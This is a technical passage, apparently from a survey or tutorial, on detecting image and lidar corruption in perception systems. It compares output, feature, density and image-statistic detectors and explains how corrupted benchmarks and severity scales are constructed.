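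Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared nearly all of these detectors on one test in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*. The normal inputs are validation photos from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The abnormal inputs are the same photos with synthetic noise, blur, weather or compression at five severities, and each photo keeps the same type of corruption at every severity. The test measures how well a detector separates corrupted photos from clean ones, not how well it detects model errors.

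### Scores from the perception model's output

The softmax score from the deer example is one minus the highest class probability. The energy score uses the overall size of the logits instead:

energy(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

A higher (less negative) energy indicates a more abnormal input. Adding 2 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 2. Corruption can affect either score only by changing the logits. The invented logits below are for a frame that shows a car.

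| Frame | Car, truck, cyclist, pedestrian | Softmax score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6, 1, 0, 2 | 0.03 | −6.03 |
| Blur halves every logit | 3, 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.21 | −3.24 |
| Blur and glare: as above, with 2 added to every logit | 5, 2.5, 2, 3 | 0.21 | −5.24 |
| Noise resembles a truck's texture | 1, 7, 0, 2 | 0.01 | −7.01 |

Blur tends to weaken the patterns the network responds to, which shrinks the logits and raises both scores. With the added glare, much of this change no longer shows in the energy score. With the noise, the network mislabels the frame, and the frame appears more normal than the clear one on both scores.

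Ordinary training doesn't prevent that last case, even for an image with no content. An all-black frame always produces the same logits, and they may well favour one class. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested such inputs on classifiers for nuts, grains and other food. Their dataset holds 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of object, photographed as they fall through an industrial sorting machine. One group of abnormal inputs imitates camera failures and corrupted data with 25 types of synthetic image, including plain black, plain white, stripes and several kinds of noise. With the threshold set to let 95% of normal images pass, the softmax score missed 62% of these synthetic images and the energy score missed 54%. Krumpl and colleagues call this miss rate FPR95, the second of the two definitions given earlier. They argue that rejecting even 5% of good produce is too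 much for a sorting plant. When 99% of normal images had to pass, the softmax score missed 80% of the synthetic ones.

Output scores also did poorly on fog in Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. The perception model was a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, trained on Cityscapes street scenes. On dense synthetic fog, the energy score had an AUROC of 49%, no better than chance, and the largest-logit score reached 63%. A segmentation network produces a set of logits for each pixel, and these must be combined into one score for the frame. Large areas of road and sky may dominate that score even when fog hides a distant pedestrian.

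### Frames with no boxes

An object-detection model returns a possibly empty list of boxes, each with a confidence. The usual way to get one score per frame is to combine the uncertainties of the few most confident boxes. Suppose the score is one minus the average confidence of the top three boxes. On a clear road, confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 give a score of 0.10. In moderate fog, the confidences fall to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the score rises to 0.40. In dense fog, the only remaining box is the truck directly ahead, at 0.90, so the score drops back to 0.10. If the model then stops detecting the truck too, there are no confidences left to average.

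The engineer then has to choose a score for frames without boxes. With a low score, the detector accepts a frame in which fog has hidden everything, while a high score triggers an alarm on every empty country road. The model returns the same empty list in both cases, so its output alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Becker and colleagues tested scores of this kind on nine object-detection models that also estimate the uncertainty of their boxes, using the three most confident boxes. Plain confidence did best at severity 5, with an AUROC of 78%, up from 53% at severity 1. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of clean photos, it missed 53% of the most severely corrupted ones. Testing on COCO probably overstates how well these scores work, because nearly every COCO photo contains an object, so a missing box suggests a problem. On a quiet motorway, a missing box would be much weaker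 evidence of one.

Some uncertainty scores fell when they should have risen. One version of DETR, a transformer-based object-detection model, predicts a spread for the position of each box. As a measure of corruption, that spread had an AUROC of 46% at severity 1 and 32% at severity 5, so the model appeared more certain about its top boxes as the photos got worse. A plausible reason is that only large, easy objects still produce confident boxes in a badly degraded photo.

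### Distances between features

Feature-based detectors don't need a box. They take the perception model's internal activations, written here as a vector f(x), and measure how far it lies from the vectors of the training images. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class mean μ_c and scales it by Σ, the covariance of the training features:

M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

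Suppose f has two independent entries, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2 over the training images. If fog moves a vector by 1 from its class mean along the first entry, M is 1²/2² = 0.25. The same move along the second entry gives 1²/0.2² = 25. The score is therefore sensitive to corruptions that change properties that varied little across the training images. If those images already varied widely in contrast, for example, a loss of contrast in fog adds little to the score.

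The nearest-neighbour score skips the class means and takes the distance to the k-th closest training image, usually after rescaling every vector to length one:

D_k(x) = ‖ f(x)/‖f(x)‖ − f(x_(k))/‖f(x_(k))‖ ‖

Rescaling feature vectors to unit length can remove the effect of a corruption. If blur turns the vector (3, 4) into (1.5, 2), both rescale to (0.6, 0.8), and the distance between them is zero. This may be why rescaling made the nearest-neighbour detector in Khazaie and colleagues' test almost insensitive to corruption. That insensitivity was useful in their test, but it is a drawback when the goal is to detect blur.

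Detection also depends on which layers supply the features. Becker and colleagues averaged the features of clean photos and scored each test photo by the angle between its features and that average. Using six layers of the object-detection model YOLOv10 instead of only the last raised AUROC from 54% to 64% at severity 1 and from 65% to 80% at severity 5. Earlier layers respond to edges and textures, which corruption alters directly, while training makes later layers less sensitive to such changes.

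GRAM is a detector that looks at textures more directly. For each pair of channels i and j in a layer, it multiplies their activations at every position p and adds up the products:

G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

GRAM stores the range of each sum of channel products over the training images and adds up how far a new image falls outside these ranges. If blur halves the activations of two channels, their product falls to a quarter, so GRAM magnifies the change. On the corrupted COCO photos, GRAM's AUROC rose from 64% at severity 1 to 86% at severity 5, while the Mahalanobis score's rose from 63% to 75% and the nearest-neighbour score's from 66% to 79%. On the synthetic camera failures in ICONIC-444, GRAM missed 0.4% of the images, compared with 24% for Mahalanobis and 20% for nearest neighbours.

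Rankings within this family are unstable. In the Cityscapes test, the nearest-neighbour score reached 57% on synthetic fog and 42% on synthetic rain, so the rainy frames tended to lie closer to the training images than clean ones did. Yet distance-based detectors were the most reliable overall, with density-based ones close behind, in a 2026 comparison of nine detectors on simulated and real driving images with three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks. Krumpl and colleagues offer part of an explanation. Feature-based detectors clearly performed best on their own images, which show one object on a constant blue background, but on ImageNet the best methods prune or rescale activations. Classes in the single-object images are much more compact in feature space, with a ratio of distance between classes to spread within them of about 3.67, against 1.31 for ImageNet. Street scenes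 are cluttered, so in this respect they probably resemble ImageNet more than the single-object images.

Corruption can also change how well a detector finds other kinds of abnormal input. Krumpl and colleagues added Gaussian noise of five strengths to the test images of an almond classifier and measured how well 22 detectors still found abnormal inputs such as glass, everyday photographs and synthetic patterns. Noise generally made the detectors worse, but the nearest-neighbour score improved at the two highest strengths on everything except other foods. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the noise adds cues that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. This result doesn't mean that the score is good at detecting noise. An evaluator who read only the improved figures might conclude that the system copes well with a noisy camera, when the almond classifier itself could be failing.

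### Why a blurred image can look more likely than a sharp one

A density-based detector fits a probability model to the training data and uses −log p(x) as its score. A Gaussian mixture describes the data as K overlapping bell curves with weights π_k:

p(f) = Σ_k π_k · N(f | μ_k, Σ_k)

A normalizing flow learns a reversible function g that turns the data into a standard bell curve, and corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around each point:

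log p(f) = log N(g(f) | 0, I) + log |det J_g(f)|

J_g is the matrix of g's derivatives. Both models can describe either raw pixels or features.

Models of pixels often do not assign a low probability to a degraded image, and a simplified example shows why. Suppose the model predicts each pixel from its neighbour and treats the difference d as normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, which fits the sharp training photos. Apart from a constant, each pixel adds d²/(2 · 10²) to the score.

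| Image | Average d² | Score per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 100 | 0.50 |
| Fog that halves the contrast | 25 | 0.125 |
| Strong blur | 9 | 0.045 |
| Sharp, with independent noise of 10 grey levels on each pixel | 300 | 1.50 |

Blur and fog make neighbouring pixels more alike, which makes the image easier to predict. Across 100,000 pixels, the blurred image scores 45,500 lower than the sharp one, so the detector rates it as far more normal. Noise has the opposite effect. The blurred image gets the lower score even though the model describes the training data correctly. The model's single most probable image is completely flat, but no training image is flat, just as 1,000 tosses of a coin slightly biased towards heads almost never come up all heads, even though that is the most probable sequence.

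One remedy is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. This would catch the blurred image in the table, but an image with the right mix of blur and noise could still have a normal likelihood.

Reconstruction-based detectors can have the same problem. They compress an image x, rebuild it as x̂, and use the error ‖x − x̂‖² as the score. Fine detail is the hardest part to rebuild, so a blurred image can have a lower error than a sharp one. In the 2026 comparison of nine detectors, reconstruction-based detectors varied more between conditions than the distance- and density-based ones.

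Fitting the density to features instead of pixels avoids the worst of this, but the result depends heavily on the features. Becker and colleagues fitted flows to the features of a standard image network. The AUROC was about 50% at severities 1 and 2, and between 62% and 74% at severity 5, depending on the layers used. They point out that a flow can't handle full-size feature maps, so they had to average each map down to a few numbers, which discards much of the local detail.

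Keser and colleagues got far better results with features from vision foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad data. They fitted densities to the features of Cityscapes training images without using any abnormal examples or the perception model. Their best network was the image encoder of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description.

| Condition (Grounding DINO features, larger encoder) | Missed by Gaussian mixture | Missed by normalizing flow |
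|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fog, lighter | 79% | 36% |
| Synthetic fog, denser | 17% | 0% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 26% | 5% |
| Synthetic rain | 0% | 0% |
| Real fog | 16% | 8% |
| Real night | 10% | 2% |
| Real rain | 60% | 35% |
| Real snow | 24% | 4% |

The threshold lets 95% of normal images pass. For the real conditions, Keser and colleagues included clear-weather images from the same dataset among the normal ones, so the detector couldn't succeed just by telling two datasets apart. The synthetic rain has drops on the lens, while the real rain images show only a wet scene, which may explain the large gap between their results.

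The foundation model seems less important for corruption than the paper's title suggests. On the denser fog, a flow using features from ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, reached an AUROC of 93% with ordinary ImageNet training and 86% with training from the foundation model CLIP. Broad pre-training helped much more with unfamiliar objects. Another foundation model, DINOv2, did badly in fog: its two best versions missed 54% and 70% of the denser fog images, even with a flow. An older score, GradNorm, measures the size of the gradients that would push the perception model's output towards "all classes equally likely". It reached an AUROC of 98% on the same fog without any foundation model, but only 61% on the synthetic camera failures in ICONIC-444, so its success in fog is a poor guide to other kinds of damage.

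Keser and colleagues also tested whether their score is useful to a perception model. They ran segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on street scenes from India and kept only the images with the highest likelihood. For one network, keeping the top quarter raised the mean overlap between predicted and true regions from 43.6% to 49.4%. The ranking therefore carries some information about errors, but this improvement required discarding three quarters of the images. At the usual threshold, the detector would have been useless for deciding which images to accept, because it flagged essentially all of the Indian images, including any that the network segmented well.

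### Brightness, entropy and other image statistics

The simplest detectors need no network. Mean brightness is the average pixel value. Entropy measures how evenly an image uses its grey levels, where q_i is the share of pixels with level i:

H = −Σ_i q_i log₂ q_i

An image that uses four brightness levels equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. Fog that merges the levels in pairs lowers it to 1 bit, and noise that spreads them evenly over eight levels raises it to 3 bits. Since corruption can push entropy either way, the score should be the distance from the average entropy of clean images. Entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling all of them would turn a street into static without changing the score. Ordinary scenes also vary widely. A tunnel is dark and a snowy field has little contrast, even when the camera is working properly.

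On the corrupted COCO photos, entropy reached an AUROC of 55% at severity 1 and 60% at severity 5. Statistics of the image's fine detail, computed from its frequency spectrum, reached 57% and 68%. BRISQUE, an image quality measure from 2012, reached 75% and 83%. It compares each pixel with the average and contrast of its neighbourhood, and its developers fitted it to people's ratings of distorted photos. At the three mildest severities it beat GRAM, Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and every other general-purpose feature score in the comparison. Evaluators should therefore include a baseline like BRISQUE, because a new detector that can't beat it hardly justifies running a neural network.

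Whole-image statistics can also miss small damage. A single stuck pixel changes the mean brightness of a one-megapixel frame by at most 255/1,000,000, or about 0.0003 grey levels. Detectors built on neural networks can be more sensitive to such damage. *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (2024), presented at the Asilomar signal-processing conference, tested current detectors on ageing sensors, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur in driving scenes. All of them had weaknesses, and changing single pixels, as happens when a sensor ages, noticeably altered their performance. A likely reason is that a convolutional network often passes on the strongest response in a neighbourhood, which one very bright pixel can supply.

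A stuck pixel affects every frame from that camera, clear or foggy, so a threshold chosen with a new camera may produce a different alarm rate after some years on the road. The test should therefore include sets in which the *normal* images also have a few stuck pixels.

### A representation trained on degraded images

All of these detectors use features or formulas that somebody developed for another purpose, apart from BRISQUE. Becker and colleagues instead trained a small additional network to describe the degradation in an image and ignore its content. It works as follows:

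1. Take features from several layers of a finished object-detection model, so that both fine texture and larger structures are available.
2. Combine them into a vector z of length one.
3. Apply the same random chain of degradations, such as blur followed by compression, to two different photos. Train the network to give the two results similar vectors, although their content differs.
4. Push the vectors of photos with other chains away. Enlarged crops of the degraded photos, which have lost further resolution, serve as especially difficult counterexamples.
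5. Average the vectors of clean photos into a reference vector μ.

For a pair of photos a and b with the same chain, the training loss is

loss(a, b) = −log [ exp(cos(z_a, z_b)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(z_a, z_j)/τ) ]

where j runs over the other vectors in the batch and τ controls how strongly the closest ones count. In operation, the abnormality score is the distance from the clean reference:

S(x) = 1 − z(x) · μ

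A photo whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the reference scores 0.05, and one with a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.8. The threshold comes only from clean validation photos.

The additional network leaves the object-detection model unchanged. Becker and colleagues also tried training a single network for both tasks, but it detected objects less well, because object detection needs features that blur does not change. Using a separate network adds 0.67 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics card.

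| Detector on corrupted COCO | AUROC, severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Missed at severity 5 with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation-trained representation (YOLOv10) | 88.6% | 89.8% | 97.1% | 8.8% |
| Activation histograms | 64.4% | 77.8% | 86.2% | 40.2% |
| GRAM | 63.9% | 77.8% | 85.9% | 45.9% |
| ARNIQA, a learned quality measure, used as a distance from clean photos | 73.6% | 80.6% | 85.7% | 37.3% |
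| BRISQUE | 74.7% | 79.1% | 82.5% | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.9% | 72.1% | 78.9% | 66.4% |
| Box confidence (best version) | 52.9% | 61.5% | 77.7% | 53.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.9% | 70.3% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
| Normalizing flow, all layers | 49.8% | 56.1% | 73.5% | 62.8% |

The lead is large, and three other object-detection models gave similar results. Without retraining, the method also reached 94% at severity 1 and 99% at severity 5 on KITTI's driving scenes. But mild corruption remains difficult in practice. A detector set to catch 95% of the severity 1 photos would also flag 57% of the clean ones.

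The AUROC at severity 1 also averages very different results. It was above 99% for noise, most kinds of blur and JPEG compression, and 98.7% for fog, but 55% for increased brightness and for spatter, which imitates drops or dirt on the lens. On a separate set of degradations like those used in training, the AUROC for darkening stayed at about 50% for the first four severities and jumped to 98% at the fifth. A car maker worried about dirty lenses or failing light would learn very little from the overall figure.

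The score also doesn't reliably measure severity. The average distance from the clean reference rose at every severity step for only 5 of the 19 corruption types, and for Gaussian noise it mostly fell as the noise got stronger. Someone who decides that an alarm becomes correct at severity 3 therefore can't simply convert that severity into a score threshold.

### The advantage of training on similar damage

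The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because it was trained on blur, noise and compression, which also appear in the test, while GRAM, Mahalanobis and the flows were trained only on clean images. Becker and colleagues generated the test corruptions with different software and settings from those used in training, but a network trained on one kind of synthetic blur still has a considerable advantage when tested on another.

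As a control, they trained an ordinary classifier to separate clean from degraded photos, using the same features and training degradations.

| Same object-detection model, several layers | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from clean photos, no degraded photos in training | 63.6% | 80.4% |
| Ordinary clean-or-degraded classifier | 85.4% | 90.2% |
| Degradation-trained representation | 88.6% | 97.1% |

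The ordinary classifier accounts for 21.8 of the 25 points gained at severity 1 (87%) and 9.8 of the 16.7 points gained at severity 5 (59%). Most of the advantage on mild corruption therefore comes from degraded photos in the training data, and the special training method matters mainly when corruption is severe. The enlarged crops seem to provide much of the method's benefit at severity 5, because without them the AUROC falls to 91.5%, close to the ordinary classifier's.

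The method is legitimate, since a manufacturer can generate as much synthetic blur as it likes and has good reason to train on it. But the figures only measure performance on damage that resembles the training damage. To estimate performance on an unforeseen fault, the evaluator would have to leave an entire group of degradations, such as every kind of noise, out of training and test on that group. Lee and Kang's experiment with left-out datasets suggests that the score could fall considerably.

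The results on real weather support the same conclusion. Becker and colleagues compared two versions of their method on clear and bad-weather images from three driving datasets. One version was also trained on synthetic weather.

| Real condition | Dataset | AUROC without synthetic weather in training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | Seeing Through Fog | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| Dense fog | Seeing Through Fog | 77.4% | 81.5% |
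| Heavy rain | Seeing Through Fog | 78.8% | 86.7% |
| Heavy rain | BDD100K | 65.0% | 88.5% |
| Heavy snow | DSERT-RoLL | 85.3% | 95.3% |
| Heavy rain | DSERT-RoLL | 64.2% | 81.3% |
| Dense fog | DSERT-RoLL | 91.0% | 97.3% |

Synthetic weather improved the score in every case, by 3 to 24 points, but the score for heavy snow in one dataset was still only 72%, far below the scores for synthetic corruption. The images are also the clearer cases, because the team removed rain images that showed little more than a wet road. In light snow, the score was 51% without synthetic weather and 81% with it.

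### What these scores leave open about errors

Becker and colleagues compared their detector's AUROC with the object-detection model's loss of accuracy for 24 degradations at five severities. The rank correlation was 0.85, so the degradations that were easiest to detect also tended to do the most harm. The linear correlation was only 0.41. Once a degradation is nearly always detectable, its AUROC can hardly rise any further, but the harm it does can still be small or large. The study did not test whether the detector's score predicts which individual images the model gets wrong.

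A detector's scores can correlate strongly with model errors across conditions but not at all within each condition. A detector that scores every mildly blurred frame 0.3 and every heavily blurred frame 0.8 ranks the two conditions perfectly. But like detector A in the earlier fog example, its scores don't separate the heavily blurred frames the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

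## Building the corrupted test set

Every figure in the previous section depends on how the test images were corrupted. Anyone building such a test set has to choose the clean images, the types and severities of corruption, and which images get which corruption. Some of these choices can change which detector ranks first.

### The ImageNet-C recipe

Most corrupted test sets follow the method in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 altered versions of each ImageNet validation image, made by applying 15 corruptions in software at five severities each.

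| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of the corruptions imitate something that happens to real cameras. Gaussian noise appears in low light, bit errors cause impulse noise, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens. The imitation can be loose. The fog, for instance, is a random cloud pattern that the software adds to the photo without any information about how far away things are.

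Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier f by adding up its error rates E over the five severities of a corruption c and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier:

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

If f gets 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of the images wrong across the five severities and AlexNet gets 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% wrong, CE is 200/300, or 0.67. The mean corruption error is the average CE over all 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions, but it also gives each error more weight on corruptions that AlexNet handled well. Because CE measures the perception model's errors, an evaluator testing a detector can use the same images but should report AUROC or FPR95 for each corruption and severity.

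Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions because they want to measure how networks handle unfamiliar ones. They supply four more (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), which Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) reserve for tuning in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. The same split works for tuning a detector. Huge web collections used for training probably already include many of these corruptions, a problem that the later LAION-C benchmark is designed to avoid.

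### Choosing the clean images

The clean images should resemble those the camera will produce, starting with their size. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), a precursor to the ImageNet-C paper, found that results on 32×32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. CIFAR-10-C, whose images are 32×32, is therefore a poor substitute for images from a car's camera.

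The clean images also have to be free of the conditions the detector should flag, and driving datasets contain plenty of rain, dirt and darkness. Michaelis and colleagues used the weather and time-of-day tags in BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, to train only on clear daytime scenes. Without such a filter, the test penalises a detector for correctly flagging these conditions. Suppose 10% of the "clean" frames show rain, and a detector scores them just like the corrupted frames but separates the other clean frames from the corrupted ones perfectly. Its AUROC can't exceed 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95, and its FPR95 is 9.5%.

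Whether an unusual frame belongs in the normal set depends on the ODD. For *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) recorded ten short clips from inside a car in Michigan, three of them at night, and made corrupted versions of each. A baseline network rated camera health from 0 to 1. Its mean rating for corrupted clips was 0.28, but it rated two of the clean night clips even lower, at 0.15 and 0.18. If the ODD includes night driving, these two clips must stay in the normal set and their low ratings count as false alarms. Otherwise, they should be left out of the normal set.

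Damage already present in the clean images also adds to the corruption the software applies. *WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) corrupted two sets of infrared images. One set consisted of compressed JPEGs from a camera on the front of a car, and severity 5 was too strong for them. The team recommends going no higher than severity 2 on that set and used severity 5 on the other, so the two averages come from tests of different strength. The limit also makes the models look more robust, because the team based it partly on how badly they performed.

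### Choosing the corruptions

ImageNet-C's software required images of a fixed size. Michaelis and colleagues adapted it to images of any size and applied it to three object-detection datasets, including the Cityscapes street scenes. On corrupted images, Faster R-CNN, a standard object-detection model, kept 60% of its clean performance on the simple photos of Pascal VOC but only 33% on Cityscapes, where its average precision fell from 36.4 to 12.2. They point to the many small objects in Cityscapes as a reason for the larger drop. Results from ordinary photos can therefore understate how much corruption degrades detection in street scenes.

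Aher's DRIVE-C has 12 video corruptions, including glare, partial lens blockage, overexposure, and underexposure. It has no object bounding boxes, so an evaluator who wants to count model errors has to add them first.

Lidar needs its own corruptions. A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, each with a position and an echo strength, so JPEG compression or defocus makes no sense for it. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, define eight lidar corruptions at three severities: fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk from other sensors, incomplete echoes, and a change of sensor. Their fog depends on distance. An echo of strength i from a point at distance R weakens to

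i′ = i · exp(−2αR)

where α describes the density of the fog and the 2 accounts for the return journey. With α = 0.02 per metre, an echo from 10 metres keeps 67% of its strength and one from 50 metres keeps 14%. If the fog itself would reflect more light than that, the software moves the point to where the fog would have produced it. For incomplete echoes, the software deletes some of the points on vehicles but keeps the box labels, because a dark car is still there when the laser fails to register it.

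The elastic transform in ImageNet-C distorts the image but leaves the bounding boxes where they were, so an object-detection model can lose points for correctly locating an object that has moved.

*MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides camera and lidar corruptions for nuScenes to test systems that combine the two sensors. Dataset names don't reliably indicate what a test contains. "nuScenes-C" refers to Kong and colleagues' eight lidar corruptions in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026), but to a different set of 27 lidar and camera corruptions in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

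*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts corruptions by cause and by visible effect to show what a test leaves out. The cause can lie in the environment, the lens and sensor, the image processing, or the transfer of data through the system. The effects include noise, blur and colour changes. The main combinations form 12 groups. Defocus, motion blur and excessive smoothing by the camera's software all look like blur, but a detector that catches one may miss the others, because defocus varies with an object's distance, motion blur varies with speed and exposure time, and smoothing is often the same across the whole image.

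The COCO-Degradation benchmark applies 59 corruptions to the 5,000 COCO validation photos: 19 from the ImageNet-C family, 24 from research on image quality, and 16 that imitate camera and system failures. The corruptions fall into 12 groups, three of which contain nothing from the ImageNet-C family: obstruction of the lens, faults in data transfer, and faults that appear only over time, such as flicker or dropped frames. All three can happen in a car, and an evaluator who uses only ImageNet-C's corruptions won't test for any of them.

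### What a severity number means

Severity 3 is only the third setting in a particular piece of software. Becker and colleagues used three established metrics to measure how much each setting changes an image. Each metric compares the corrupted copy with the clean original.

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) uses the mean squared difference between pixel values, MSE:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

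A typical difference of 10 grey levels gives an MSE of 100 and a PSNR of 28.1 decibels. Doubling the difference to 20 grey levels reduces the PSNR to 22.1 decibels, so a lower PSNR means stronger damage.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares small windows of the two images, x and y, by their means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_xy, with small constants c₁ and c₂ to keep the division stable:

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂))

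Identical images score 1. Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, so that higher means worse.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between their features. Identical images score 0.

Two of the corruptions in COCO-Degradation are called "Gaussian blur". One belongs to the ImageNet-C family, and the other comes from the training of ARNIQA, the learned quality measure compared in the previous section.

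| Severity | PSNR in dB, ImageNet-C / ARNIQA | LPIPS, ImageNet-C / ARNIQA | 1 − SSIM, ImageNet-C / ARNIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 / 50.0 | 0.171 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 |
| 2 | 24.3 / 35.6 | 0.316 / 0.026 | 0.009 / 0.009 |
| 3 | 22.9 / 27.4 | 0.402 / 0.161 | 0.015 / 0.081 |
| 4 | 21.9 / 24.2 | 0.462 / 0.300 | 0.021 / 0.202 |
| 5 | 20.8 / 21.3 | 0.544 / 0.491 | 0.032 / 0.393 |

Severity 4 of the ARNIQA blur is about as strong as severity 2 of the ImageNet-C blur, measured by PSNR and LPIPS. At severity 1, the ARNIQA blur leaves the image practically unchanged. If all five severities count equally as abnormal, a fifth of the "abnormal" images are practically clean. Even a perfect detector can only perform at chance on those images, which limits its AUROC to about 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

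SSIM gives the opposite ranking at severity 3, with the ARNIQA blur five times as strong. The metrics measure different things, but these SSIM values may also not be comparable. ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise and a simulated bad-pixel fault both have a PSNR of 10.6 decibels, yet their values of 1 − SSIM are 0.067 and 0.775. A gap this large between two kinds of noise suggests that the software computed SSIM with different settings for the two families. An evaluator should compute all SSIM values with the same code.

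Severity levels aren't comparable across corruptions within a single family either. ImageNet-C's mildest fog has a PSNR of 13.9 decibels, while its strongest JPEG compression has 24.4. For some corruptions, distortion doesn't even increase consistently with severity. By all three metrics, the elastic transform is strongest at severity 2. This complicates the earlier finding that the degradation-trained detector's average score rose at every step for only 5 of 19 corruptions, since some of those steps didn't increase the damage. But the distortion from Gaussian noise does rise steadily, so the problem in that case is with the detector.

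Even a well-ordered scale doesn't measure how much a corruption harms the perception model. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested object-detection models that search drone images for missing people. For eight of their nine corruptions, they chose a measurable property, such as contrast or mean brightness, and checked on 20 images that its average moved in the right direction with each severity. Their smoke and dust both follow the standard formula for haze:

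I = J · t + A · (1 − t)

J is the clear image, t is the share of its light that gets through, and A is the colour of the haze. Smoke is grey and smooth, while dust is brown, patchy and grainy. At severity 3, the two have nearly the same contrast, 0.0475 for smoke and 0.0489 for dust. On the SARD dataset, YOLOv11 found 89.1% of the people in clear images, 39.1% in smoke and 5.8% in dust. Dust did more harm than smoke in all 18 comparisons across models, datasets and severities. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test whether its colour, patchiness or grain was responsible.

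The length of their motion blur is a fixed share of the image width, so at severity 3 the blur spans 100 pixels on one dataset and 16 on the other, though most people in both datasets are of similar size in pixels. At that severity, YOLOv11 found 0.3% of the people in the first dataset and 47.8% in the second. An evaluator who wants comparable results should set the blur length relative to the size of the objects that matter.

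DRIVE-C shows how hard it can be to rank severity. Aher calculates the correct health rating from the severity setting and a weight for each corruption, so it falls at every severity step. The baseline network's ratings fell at every step for only 6 of the 12 corruptions. Their correlation with the correct rating was 0.77 for underexposure but −0.16 for sensor noise, for which the mean rating was 0.39 at severity 1, 0.52 at severity 3 and 0.46 at severity 5. The network may be insensitive to noise, or video compression may have removed some of the noise when Aher saved the clips. Measuring PSNR on the saved files would help to distinguish these explanations.

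When a system has several sensors, the severity levels also need to match across them. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) defines easy, medium and hard rain by an image library's density setting for the camera (0.01, 0.10 and 0.20) and by a separate simulator's rainfall rate for lidar (0.20, 1.56 and 7.29), with no common measurement linking the two. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) includes three simulations of lidar fog, each with its own three levels.

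Physical units avoid much of this confusion. Foggy Cityscapes, which adds synthetic fog to Cityscapes, defines its three fog levels by an attenuation coefficient β of 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02 per metre. Contrast falls with distance d as exp(−βd). If visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, it is about 3/β, or 600, 300 and 150 metres for the three levels. An ODD that requires at least 200 metres of visibility therefore excludes only the third level.

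### Which severities count towards the score

The usual summary averages all severities with equal weight, as if severity 1 and severity 5 were equally common. Weighting conditions by how often they occur is part of the safety argument, but just changing which severities are included can reverse a ranking. In the previous section's comparison on corrupted COCO photos, BRISQUE has a higher average AUROC than GRAM over severities 1, 3 and 5 (78.8% vs. 75.9%), but GRAM has the higher average when severity 1 is excluded (81.9% vs. 80.8%).

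Averaging the results is also different from pooling the images. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) used Foggy Cityscapes to test a detector that fits a Gaussian mixture to the features of a segmentation network.

| Fog | AUROC | FPR95 | Segmentation quality of a second network (mean overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.005 | 67.8% | 84.3% | 75.8% |
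| β = 0.01 | 87.2% | 44.8% | 73.6% |
| β = 0.02 | 98.5% | 7.0% | 68.5% |
| Average of the three levels | 84.5% | 45.3% | – |
| All fog images in one pool | 84.5% | 64.1% | – |

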